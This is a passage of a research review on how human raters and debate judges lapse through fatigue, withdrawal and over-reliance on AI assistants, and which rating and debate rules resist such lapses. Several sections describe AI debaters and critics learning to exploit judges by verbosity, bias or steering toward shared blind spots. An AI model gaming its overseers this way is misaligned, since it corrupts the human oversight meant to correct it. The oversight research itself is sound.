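| Majority of three raters per judgement | 98% | 86% |

Using three raters triples the work, and if the same people do it, their error rate may rise. Majority voting also does not correct mistakes that raters share. If two of the five percentage points of error come from items that every rater gets wrong, a majority of three gets the whole right only 63% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 67%.

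The 36% figure assumes that mistakes fall evenly across reports, but a tired rater's mistakes probably come close together, so the same error rate would spoil fewer reports. In the extreme case, where every judgement in 5% of the reports is wrong and all the others are right, 95% of the reports contain no mistakes.

An assistant trained on careless labels repeats their errors when it helps judges at the next level. Suppose the raters who train a citation checker accept any source whose title mentions the right subject. The checker learns to do the same, and it gives the same wrong answers to every judge who uses it, including one who is fresh and careful. Adding more judges at that level doesn't help unless some of them open the source.

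To keep mistakes from growing, Leike and colleagues suggested using several assistants, or training some to look for mistakes. These safeguards work only if the assistants fail in different ways, which is hard to arrange when they all learn from the same raters.

### Checking less when the assistant is usually right

People tend to check a machine less when it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency. A related term, automation bias, means assuming that a machine's answer is correct and paying too little attention to contrary evidence. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that this bias gets worse as mental load increases and occurs even when people have only one task. Judges assessing a long report carry a heavy mental load, so they may be especially prone to it.

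Relying on the assistant can also be a reasonable way to save effort. If checking an answer takes three minutes and the assistant is wrong once in 20 answers, a rater spends an hour checking for each mistake found. If it is wrong once in 100, the rater spends five hours. Better assistants therefore make withdrawal more tempting, and because the remaining mistakes are rare, people tend to miss them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that a rater "spoon-fed" with a persuasive explanation might always defer.

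Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's research on helping raters, explained that an assistant may raise their overall accuracy while making them worse on the items it gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide this problem, called over-reliance. Under-reliance is when raters answer wrongly even though the assistant is right.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues reported the results a year later in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people on Prolific to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

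| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict lowered raters' accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the assistant was wrong, even though the researchers had repeatedly warned them that it could mislead. These raters also under-relied on the assistant at times, and were wrong on 14% of the sentences it got right. Showing raters only quotations, which left them to reach the verdict themselves, was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

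One group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-turn debate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not reliably different from that of raters with no help, and it varied little with whether the assistant's own verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that this group may have disengaged because they faced twice as much text as any other group. The researchers did not measure how much of it anyone read.

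The benefit also faded in a later round with the same pool of raters. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate. Experienced raters may gain little from help that suits beginners, and may copy its mistakes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) bears more directly on splitting up a task. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. On the questions the AI got right, people were 25.1 points less accurate with help on subtasks than with the leading answers. This implies that help on subtasks was no better than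 no help and may have been worse, so splitting up a task doesn't guarantee that people can use the parts.

### Deferring after 20 minutes of research

A judge can defer to an AI without being lazy. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues first re-examined a well-known 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. This looked like evidence that people could get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it.

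There may be a simpler explanation for the results on one of the two sets of questions, a test of factual knowledge. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. In the transcripts, conversations that ended in a right answer had fewer human turns on average than those that ended in a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6), and people did best when they asked the model nothing.

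This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without the person really checking the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person would guess on the other 60 and score about 55. Copying the model on those 60 would raise the score to 82, above the model's 70, although the person has no idea which of the copied answers are wrong. This strategy provides no oversight when a model answers questions that no judge can.

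The transcripts don't prove that people used it. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the second set of questions, about long stories that participants had too little time to read, the number of turns was unrelated to accuracy.

Two new experiments gave people more structured help. In the first, 192 people on Prolific each answered four two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time and would have done better by copying the model, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

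In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions each over several weeks, covering contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so the human research did not improve on its accuracy.

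Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This was partly due to GPT-4's research suggestions. On the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

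People who spend 20 minutes on a question have not withdrawn in the usual sense. Confirmation bias and lack of expertise are likelier causes than withdrawal, though Recchia and colleagues also suspect that the extra mental load led some participants to follow the suggestions mechanically. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. The researchers stress that they tested only simple forms of help, and that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general.

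### Putting the parts back together

Even correct small judgements can add up to a wrong verdict. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes ten hypothetical papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. All ten might depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the papers were independent, together they would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. If an error in the theory would invalidate all ten, together they may justify odds of little more than 2 to 1.

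A judge who checks ten papers separately can be fresh and careful, assess each one correctly, and still be far too confident about the system because the results depend on one another. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal this, since a group of results can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Short, separate tasks can therefore hide the dependence that the final judge needs to know about. The researchers add that experts will disagree about some of the smaller tasks, but they still think splitting the work is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

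People have tested parts of recursive reward modelling, but apparently not the full method. The book experiment comes closest, since people trained the model at several levels. Wu and colleagues say it can count as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. However, every level involved the same task, a fixed rule divided the text, and raters couldn't consult the original. McAleese and colleagues called their critic only the first step of the method, and did not know when a second would be worthwhile. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues still listed recursive reward modelling among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. None of these experiments tested whether judges at one level caught a rater's lapse at the previous one.

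## Do breaks, pay and attention checks keep judges attentive?

Employers can try to keep raters attentive with breaks, bonuses and hidden tests. In experiments, breaks kept some crowdworkers at a task longer but did not clearly make them more accurate. Bonuses and tests can discourage guessing, but they can also reward people who copy the popular answer or ask a chatbot.

### Short breaks

Breaks are meant to relieve boredom and restore attention. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested this with 270 workers on Mechanical Turk, 30 in each of nine groups. The workers rated Wikipedia articles, judged whether to merge database entries, or identified the subjects of images. Each had at least an hour of work available and could stop at any time. Some groups had no breaks, some occasionally saw a comic, and others played a game in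 which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds.

The researchers' regression estimates imply that breaks changed the amount of work people did by these factors:

| Task | Comic, compared with no breaks | Game, compared with no breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as much | 3.0 times as much |
| Merging database entries | 2.8 times as much | 1.3 times as much (could be chance) |
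| Identifying images | 1.5 times as much (could be chance) | 0.5 times as much |

These figures are rough because each group had only 30 workers. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suspect that the game distracted people from the quick, easy image task, and that breaks help more when they resemble the task.

Workers who had breaks were slightly faster and more accurate, but both differences could be due to chance. Average accuracy can also hide a benefit if breaks lead workers to stay longer. Suppose a worker without breaks does 20 items and gets 90% right. With breaks, the same worker gets 92% of the first 20 right and 84% of another 20. The average falls to 88%, although the breaks improved the work on the first 20. Researchers should compare accuracy at the same point in the session.

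A follow-up by Dai and colleagues (2015) used the same kinds of task and, about every ten minutes, offered workers a game or an instalment of a story, which they could skip. According to a reader's notes on *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, both diversions raised retention by about 20% on the Wikipedia task, and neither affected accuracy on any task.

Research on other kinds of work has found a similar gap between how people feel and how they perform. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) pooled 22 samples with 2,335 people. Short breaks made people feel more energetic and less tired, by about 0.35 standard deviations each, but did not significantly improve performance. A rater may correctly report feeling less tired after a break and still make as many mistakes.

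Breaks also take up paid time, and people need a moment to find their place again. Losing their place matters more with a debate than with an image, because a judge who stops halfway through a transcript may forget which objections the debaters have answered. Shorter tasks are easier to resume. In *Break It Down* (2015), people did arithmetic, sorting and transcription either as one large task or in small pieces. Working in pieces took longer in total but produced better work, and may have made interruptions less harmful.

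### Session limits and task rotation

A session limit is meant to stop people before they tire. Experiments that randomly limit AI raters' hours are hard to find, and evidence from other jobs doesn't support any single limit. People watching for rare signals can get worse at it within half an hour, while the Swedish nurses' urgency ratings barely changed after 6.5 hours.

Limits on working time also raise costs. An employer who needs 60 hours of judging could hire ten people for six hours each or 30 people for two. If every judge needs half an hour of paid training, the two-hour limit raises total paid time from 65 hours to 75, or by 15%. The limit may also fail to reduce tiredness, because someone who needs a full day's income can log in to another platform and keep judging there.

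Rotating raters between tasks could relieve boredom without shortening the day. But switching has its own drawback, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest that strain from labelling harmful material could affect raters' choices when they move to comparing chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on how often this happens, but a rotation schedule should at least avoid having raters judge replies to upset users straight after labelling descriptions of violence.

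### Higher pay and bonuses

*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation (Beck, 2025), reviews several studies in which higher wages attracted more work but did not necessarily improve it. Low pay is still a risk, because crowdworkers on one forum thought it more acceptable to rush a badly paid task than a fairly paid one. Higher pay could give raters a reason to try harder, but it may also attract different people, so a change in quality doesn't prove that the same workers put in more effort.

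Paying a bonus for accuracy rewards good work more directly. Of the four studies that Beck cites on such bonuses, one found that they improved the data and three did not. The bonuses may have been too small to justify the extra effort, or people may already have been doing their best. A bonus might persuade a rater to look up a rule about tenants' notice periods, but it won't help a rater judge code in a programming language they can't read.

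The form of the bonus also affects how much raters gain from improving. Suppose an employer hides 20 questions with known answers in a batch and pays $10 to anyone who gets at least 16 right. A rater who is right 80% of the time has a 63% chance of the bonus. Improving to 90% raises that chance to 96%, which adds about $3.30 to the rater's expected pay. Improving from 90% to 95% adds only about 40 cents, and improving from 50% to 60% adds about 45 cents. If the employer instead pays 50 cents for each right answer, every ten-point improvement adds $1.

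In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mathematically compared an all-or-nothing bonus with proportional pay, which rises steadily with measured quality. They assumed that raters can choose any level of effort and dislike financial risk, and calculated how much worse off the employer is than if it could observe effort directly. With n checked answers, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Checking 100 answers instead of 25 would therefore reduce the loss to about 42% of its original size with the all-or-nothing bonus and 25% with proportional pay. These results are theoretical, and real raters may not respond to incentives so precisely.

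A more practical problem with both bonuses is that, if a chatbot answers the hidden questions well, judges can earn the money most easily by pasting the questions into it.

Workers can be motivated by purpose as well as money. Beck describes an experiment in which workers who believed their labels would help medical research were more willing to take part and did more work. Organizations can tell raters truthfully what their verdicts are for at almost no cost.

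### Why paying for agreement is different

Employers often don't know the right answers, so they may pay raters for agreeing with one another. This rewards raters for correctly guessing what others will say. Suppose a rater earns 50 cents whenever their answer matches another rater's. If 60% of raters choose the wrong answer to a question, a rater who knows the right one can expect 20 cents for giving it and 30 cents for giving the wrong one.

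Paying raters when their answers match also rewards people who don't read. Two raters who always choose the answer on the left will always match. An employer can remove this reward by taking how often two raters match on the same question and subtracting how often their answers match on different questions. The raters who always choose left match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

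The correction doesn't stop raters who always pick the longer answer. If the software shuffles which side each answer appears on, two such raters match 100% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, a difference of 50 points. If 80% of attentive raters prefer the same answer in each pair, two of them match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones. That difference is 18 points, so the shortcut pays almost three times as well as reading.

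### Attention checks and repeated items

A traditional attention check tells people which option to choose, for example "select 'strongly agree' here". A skimming rater can spot it because it looks different from the real work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend comparisons that look like ordinary ones but have a nearly certain answer. In experiments on Prolific, these "golden questions" revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional checks did.

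The certainty matters because attentive people can reasonably disagree. On a pair where 80% of attentive raters choose A, a guesser is 2.5 times as likely as an attentive rater to choose B (50% versus 20%). If 99% choose A, the guesser is 50 times as likely to choose B.

Suppose a rater guesses on 30% of items and so gets 15% of golden questions wrong. An employer who flags anyone with two or more mistakes in 20 golden questions has an 82% chance of catching this rater. A careful rater who gets 1% of golden questions wrong has less than a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged.

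However, a question that almost everyone gets right is usually easy, and a tired rater may still answer it correctly while missing subtle flaws elsewhere. Golden questions are therefore better at detecting withdrawal than fatigue. An employer can make a hard question whose correct answer is certain by planting a small error in a good response. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to help choose their questions. If the model scores longer responses higher, as raters tend to, people who pick the longer response may pass.

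Experts can check ordinary answers instead, but Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because a rater may disagree with the expert for good reasons. They propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. If an attentive rater gives the same answer to a repeated item 95% of the time, someone who guesses on 30% of items will give the same answer about 72% of the time. Repeated items don't catch raters who make the same mistake twice, including those who use a shortcut, and a rater who recognises a repeat can copy the earlier answer.

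Reading-time limits detect verdicts given too quickly for anyone to have read the text. But a minimum time only makes raters wait and doesn't ensure that they read, and it can penalise experienced workers who have become faster without losing accuracy. Near-perfect results on attention checks don't prove that a person did the work, because AI tools can pass them too, as Westwood's survey agent showed for the standard ones.

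### Who remains after exclusions

Removing raters who fail a check can change whose judgements are in the data. In a study of US residents that Beck co-wrote, people whose first language was not English labelled fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. A check that depends on fluent English would remove non-native speakers more often, so the remaining labels would make the tweets look more hateful even if everyone had been paying attention.

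Removing raters after a single failed check can also remove the people who do the most work. If a careful rater fails 1% of checks, the chance of at least one failure is 18% after 20 checks and 63% after 100. Employers should judge raters by their failure rate rather than by whether they have ever failed.

Screening people before they start can prompt false answers. Beck cites a study in which people claimed to have an autistic child about twice as often when the task required it. Asking raters whether they are nurses or programmers may therefore favor people who are willing to lie about their job.

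### Screen layout and instructions

Screen design can change how people judge the same item. Beck and colleagues asked people whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, and the labels differed depending on whether the two questions appeared on one screen or two. A tweet also seemed less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. Showing items in random order spreads that effect across them but doesn't remove it from individual judgements.

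Task layout can also reward withdrawal. In another of Beck's experiments, people reviewing labels they believed an AI had produced were less likely to correct a label if flagging the error meant supplying the right value. Employers who want raters to report mistakes should let them do so with one click and ask for details later. Requiring a reason for every verdict might make raters think harder, but it also makes every item take longer. Beck reports that experienced crowdworkers were less likely to give reasons when doing so was optional.

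Survey researchers have long tested wording and layout before collecting data. Eckman (2025), a survey methodologist, recommends doing the same for AI training data and writing instructions that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine their answers, and partly content moderation, because the answers help determine what a model may output. They conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example in establishing whom the raters represent and whether the questions measure what developers intend.

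Their argument implies that a rater who passes every attention check may be following instructions carefully without expressing a preference of their own, because developers tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer. D'Alonzo and colleagues base their case partly on OpenAI's published documents, not on an experiment, so it doesn't show how much survey methods would improve the data. Outsiders can't easily find out either, because according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

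### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

A more ambitious remedy is to give each item to whoever is in the best state to judge it. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that ranks annotators by mood, fatigue and past accuracy. The system was used with active learning, which selects the items whose labels are expected to help the model most. It led to fewer labelling errors than a method that ignored mood and fatigue, but the trained models were only slightly more accurate.

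Mortágua simulated the annotators, programming fatigue to worsen their performance by 2% in some tests and 4% in others, then gave the system information about their fatigue. The results show that such information is useful if fatigue has the assumed effect and the system can measure it, but neither condition was tested on real people.

Real raters who need the money would also have a reason to hide tiredness if reporting it meant getting less work. Measuring tiredness through a camera or typing patterns would be intrusive, and slow, careful readers might be misclassified as tired. Giving the hardest items to the freshest people also makes late items easier than early ones, which could hide a decline.

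### A monitoring plan for one rater's day

Suppose a rater makes 120 comparisons in six hours, in blocks of 20. Each block contains 15 new pairs, repeats of three of those pairs, and two pairs with known answers. Each repeat comes at least eight items after the original, with the two answers swapped, so a rater who always clicks left will contradict themselves. In one of the known-answer pairs the better answer is obvious, and in the other a subtle flaw has been planted in one answer, which is the longer one half the time.

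The software shuffles the items across the day and records every break and the time spent on each item. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack time on task, breaks and workload, so even these simple records would be an improvement. On half the days, chosen at random, the rater gets a ten-minute paid break after every block. On the other days, the rater gets one 50-minute break after the third block, so the total rest is the same. The extra items take up a quarter of the rater's working time.

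The employer then compares the last three blocks with the first three:

| Change in the last three blocks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More contradictions, more known answers wrong, much shorter reading times | Withdrawal |
| More subtle flaws missed, reading times unchanged | Fatigue |
| Few contradictions, but more mistakes where the longer answer is worse | A length shortcut |
| Shorter reading times, accuracy unchanged | Practice |

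A rater has probably stopped trying if they contradict themselves on none of the nine morning repeats but four of the nine afternoon ones, and their reading time falls from three minutes to one. One day is often not enough to tell, though. Flagging anyone with three or more contradictions in an afternoon catches only about half of raters who guess on 30% of afternoon items. Over five days there are 45 afternoon repeats, and flagging anyone with seven or more contradictions catches about 98% of these raters. If attentive raters answer repeats consistently 95% of the time, each rule would flag fewer than 1% of them.

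When a check flags a rater, the first response should be paid rest and a conversation, because raters who expect to lose pay will look for ways to beat the checks. If the rater's accuracy recovers after breaks, they were probably tired or bored. If it was low from the first block, training or a different task is more likely to help than rest.

The plan can't detect a small decline in one person. One rater makes only six known-answer judgements in each half of the day, and detecting a five-point fall requires about 1,100 from each half. A hundred raters on the same plan would make enough in two days to show whether the group was getting worse.

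## Which debate and rating rules still work when judges lapse?

Some judges will lapse however well their employer treats them. The rules of a debate or rating task can make lapses less likely or stop one bad verdict from deciding the outcome. Direct tests of such rules have mostly used AI judges or people who had already passed an attention check.

### Simple rules

In the table, "tested" means researchers compared results with and without the rule, and "used" means they adopted it without such a comparison. An "inferred" rule responds to a mistake that judges make, but the evidence that it would help is indirect.

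| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Word limits on each turn | Tested with AI judges, used with people |
| Compulsory reading of every turn | Used with people, as a minimum time per speech |
| Another round after a very early verdict or a change of mind | Inferred |
| Balanced speaking order | Used with people and AI judges |
| Setting aside verdicts given with low confidence | Tested on existing verdicts from people |
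| Checklists for the judge | Inferred |
| Restricting debaters to a calm style | Proposed |
| Rewriting arguments in a neutral tone | Inferred |

Word limits have the best evidence. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that won by writing at length, and word limits stopped it from winning that way. The researchers enforced the limits by deducting reward in proportion to the excess words. With the loosest limit, 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again, although the solver's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

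Even under a word limit, a debater can make more claims than its opponent has room to answer. A limit on new claims, such as two per turn, would address this more directly, but someone would have to decide what counts as one claim.

To make judges read the whole debate, an interface could show one turn at a time and unlock the verdict after the last. Judges could no longer submit a verdict after only the opening statements, though they could still click through the rest without reading. A short question about each turn would make that harder but give every judge more work. Debaters would also need a word limit, or a long-winded one could wear the judge out.

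In the 2023 human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who stopped after a single round gave about three times as many wrong verdicts as judges who switched answers and stopped immediately. A two-round minimum would therefore cover more mistakes than a rule requiring an extra round after a judge switches answers. The two-round minimum would have added only about 5% to the total number of rounds.

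In debates run by Carro and colleagues, most people who changed their minds switched to the right answer. Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Of the 80 people in consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. A change of mind is therefore more suspect in consultancy, but another round with the same consultant may not correct it.

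Speaking order can bias alert judges too, as the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues suggest. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn at the same time, then presented every debate in both orders. Balancing the order turns a consistent advantage for one position into random error, which averaging can shrink, but it doesn't correct any single verdict.

Carro and colleagues also checked whether judges' confidence could identify weak verdicts. People who had read a debate on the question were right in 61.3% of their verdicts. Of the verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. Keeping only confident verdicts could easily fail in consultancy, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 but accuracy did not improve. It would also fail with a judge who skims and feels sure. Letting an AI judge declare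 a draw did not help in early experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

A checklist could ask the judge whether each side has answered the other's main objection, and whether any key word has changed meaning. Judges in OpenAI's human debates had trouble with both. A judge who has stopped trying can tick every box, so the list should sometimes include a plainly false statement about the transcript.

Requiring the AI to structure its answer may work less well. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. They also showed the judge two solutions side by side, as most rating tasks do. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

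In a hostile debate, another AI could rewrite both sides' arguments in a neutral tone before the judge reads them. Debaters could then criticise freely without their insults reaching the judge. But the rewriter could drop a fact or soften a valid accusation, so a developer should test whether readers of the original and readers of the rewrite list the same claims. Removing bold type and capital letters is a safer first step, because simple software can do it without changing the wording.

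### Juries

With a jury, several people judge the same debate and the majority verdict decides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews the mathematics, which began with the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each juror is right more often than not and jurors make mistakes independently, larger juries are more accurate.

Suppose five judges are each right 65% of the time, for example because they are right 80% of the time when they read properly but guess on half the debates. Their majority vote is right about 76% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 65% of the time, the same as a single judge, if they all err on the same debates.

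Real juries probably fall in between. If all five judges lapse on the same debates, perhaps because those transcripts are the longest, and then guess separately, the majority is right 72% of the time. A single judge who always reads is right 80% of the time, which is better than any of these juries. A majority of five judges who always read would be right 94% of the time.

A jury could also make lapses more common, because a juror who knows that four others are judging the same debate has less reason to read closely. If this lowered each juror's accuracy from 65% to 58%, the majority would be right about 65% of the time, no better than a single judge working alone.

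Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify a bias that jurors share. Debaters can make this worse by steering the argument towards the judges' blind spots. For example, judges might be right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 20% of the time on misleading ones. A majority vote of five such judges is right only 6% of the time on a misleading question. The jury still does better overall than a single judge if a quarter of questions are misleading (72% against 65%), but it does worse if training teaches debaters to make three-quarters of them misleading (28% against 35%).

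Carro and colleagues tested voting among human judges. Single judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The researchers later sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, so the participants did not know they belonged to a jury. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

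Both figures describe groups, so most of that rise comes from the debate. To see what voting added, the groups should be compared with individual judges after the debate, about 59% of whom were right in the experiments that supplied the groups. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. Weighting votes by confidence got only two more of the 72 groups right, which could easily be due to chance.

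The jurors were also fairly attentive. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people for all their experiments and kept 507. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the participants' prior beliefs. The results therefore don't show how well voting protects against jurors who are inattentive or rush.

In one experiment, discussion did not make judges' votes more accurate. Groups of two to four people read the debate, then talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A developer with several judges should probably collect their verdicts separately.

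### Arguments with room for mistakes

Five jurors take five times as much human time as one unless each has less to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how little of a debate a judge needs, in principle, to inspect. In one of their protocols, one debater writes out every step of a calculation. The other either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of a million simple logical steps, the judge needs about 23 bits (yes-or-no values), 20 to find the step and three to check it.

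Real arguments rarely break into steps that small, and the 23-bit figure doesn't measure how many minutes the check takes. The proof also assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. But reducing a debate to one small check makes lapses easier to correct. If a judge gets the check wrong 5% of the time, a majority of three independent judges gets it wrong 0.7% of the time, and none of them has to read the whole transcript.

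Another approach requires arguments that still hold when one part fails. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from those on her list, and has at least a 25% chance of finding a false entry (1/6 divided by 2/3).

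If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false entry could overturn it. Bob's chance of finding that entry in one try is only 2%. Under the proposed rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

The proof treats the judge's answer about each paper as correct. Suppose judges get 5% of these checks wrong, independently of one another. To catch a dishonest Alice 95% of the time, Bob would need about 11 checks. If a single failed check made Alice lose, an honest Alice would lose 43% of the time because of judges' mistakes. Running 30 checks and requiring five failures for a loss would work better. An honest Alice would then lose less than 2% of the time, and a dishonest Alice with a quarter of her list false would lose about 94% of the time.

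This works because the mistakes are random. Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* deals with people who are consistently wrong about some questions, when nobody knows which ones. It assumes only that they are wrong on no more than a small fraction of questions, called ε (epsilon). The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
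2. The argument breaks down into small questions that people answer.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark no more than a fraction ε of questions.
4. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her claim still holds.

If people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of the questions, an honest Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. Human error then can't make a false claim win. But a dishonest Bob can overturn correct answers, so a true claim needs a margin of support. Suppose Alice needs a majority of 100 answers and ε is 5%. If 60 answers favour her, Bob can change five of them and she still wins with 55. If only 53 favour her, she ends up with 48 and loses, even if all 53 were correct.

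Bob's rule may have to cover far more questions than anyone could list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, asking it about each question, and resetting it each time so that it can't adapt its answers as the debate goes on. The system can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. However, Bob would have to think through much of the dispute before being copied, which could be very hard. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is less sure what would happen with realistic ones.

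Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, similarly assume that changing a fraction ε of the human answers never changes the result. They suggest making a task robust in this way by rephrasing a question or by taking the majority answer from several people. Rephrasing should help when an answer depends on the wording, but not when people hold the same false belief however the question is worded.

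Robustness also makes checking easier, because an AI can report a wrong result only if more than a fraction ε of the human answers it reports are false. If ε is 5%, checking 59 of them at random would reveal a false one at least 95% of the time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also restricts its method to robust tasks.

### Why the choice of questions matters

People's error rate depends on which questions they answer. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with those that trained debaters would bring up. Suppose people get 10,000 of a million ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1%. Debaters searching for winning arguments might settle on 5,000 strange questions that are all among those 10,000. People would then be wrong on every question in the debate, despite their 1% error rate on ordinary questions.

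If Bob's 1% allowance also refers to ordinary questions, he can mark all 5,000, and true claims based on them would lose along with false ones. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai gives the example of a debate over whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so Bob could overturn every answer that might help Alice.

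The developer could instead count only the questions that come up in debates, which limits Bob much more. Those questions are easy to record once the debaters have finished training. But the developer then has to make the much stronger assumption that people are right on 99% of them, including the strange ones.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes give more accurate answers for comparison. Alternatively, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, though the resulting tolerance may still be too small to be safe.

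### Fatigue errors and blind spots

Irving notes that developers may be able to deal separately with errors whose location they know. If fatigue errors cluster late in a session, timestamps show roughly where they are. Suppose judges get 2% of questions wrong in the first four hours of the day and 8% in the last two, for an average of 4%. A developer could set ε at 4% throughout, which would defeat some true claims with narrow support. Or it could have fresh judges redo the last third of the answers, which would lower the error rate to 2% and require a third more answers.

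The 4% average would be misleading if one judge answered all of a debate's questions at the end of the day, because that debate's error rate would be 8%. Spreading each debate's questions randomly across judges and hours avoids this and prevents debaters from predicting which questions will reach a tired judge. Random assignment doesn't help with a blind spot that fresh judges share, and debaters can discover it by trial and error during training.

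These advantages depend on lapses being concentrated late in the session. The evidence for that is mixed, and withdrawal can start immediately. In Anthropic's experiment, about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even when it came early. Tired judges may also fail mainly on long or technical questions. Debaters could then learn to exploit those questions, as they would a blind spot, without knowing any judge's schedule.

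### Judges that do not tire

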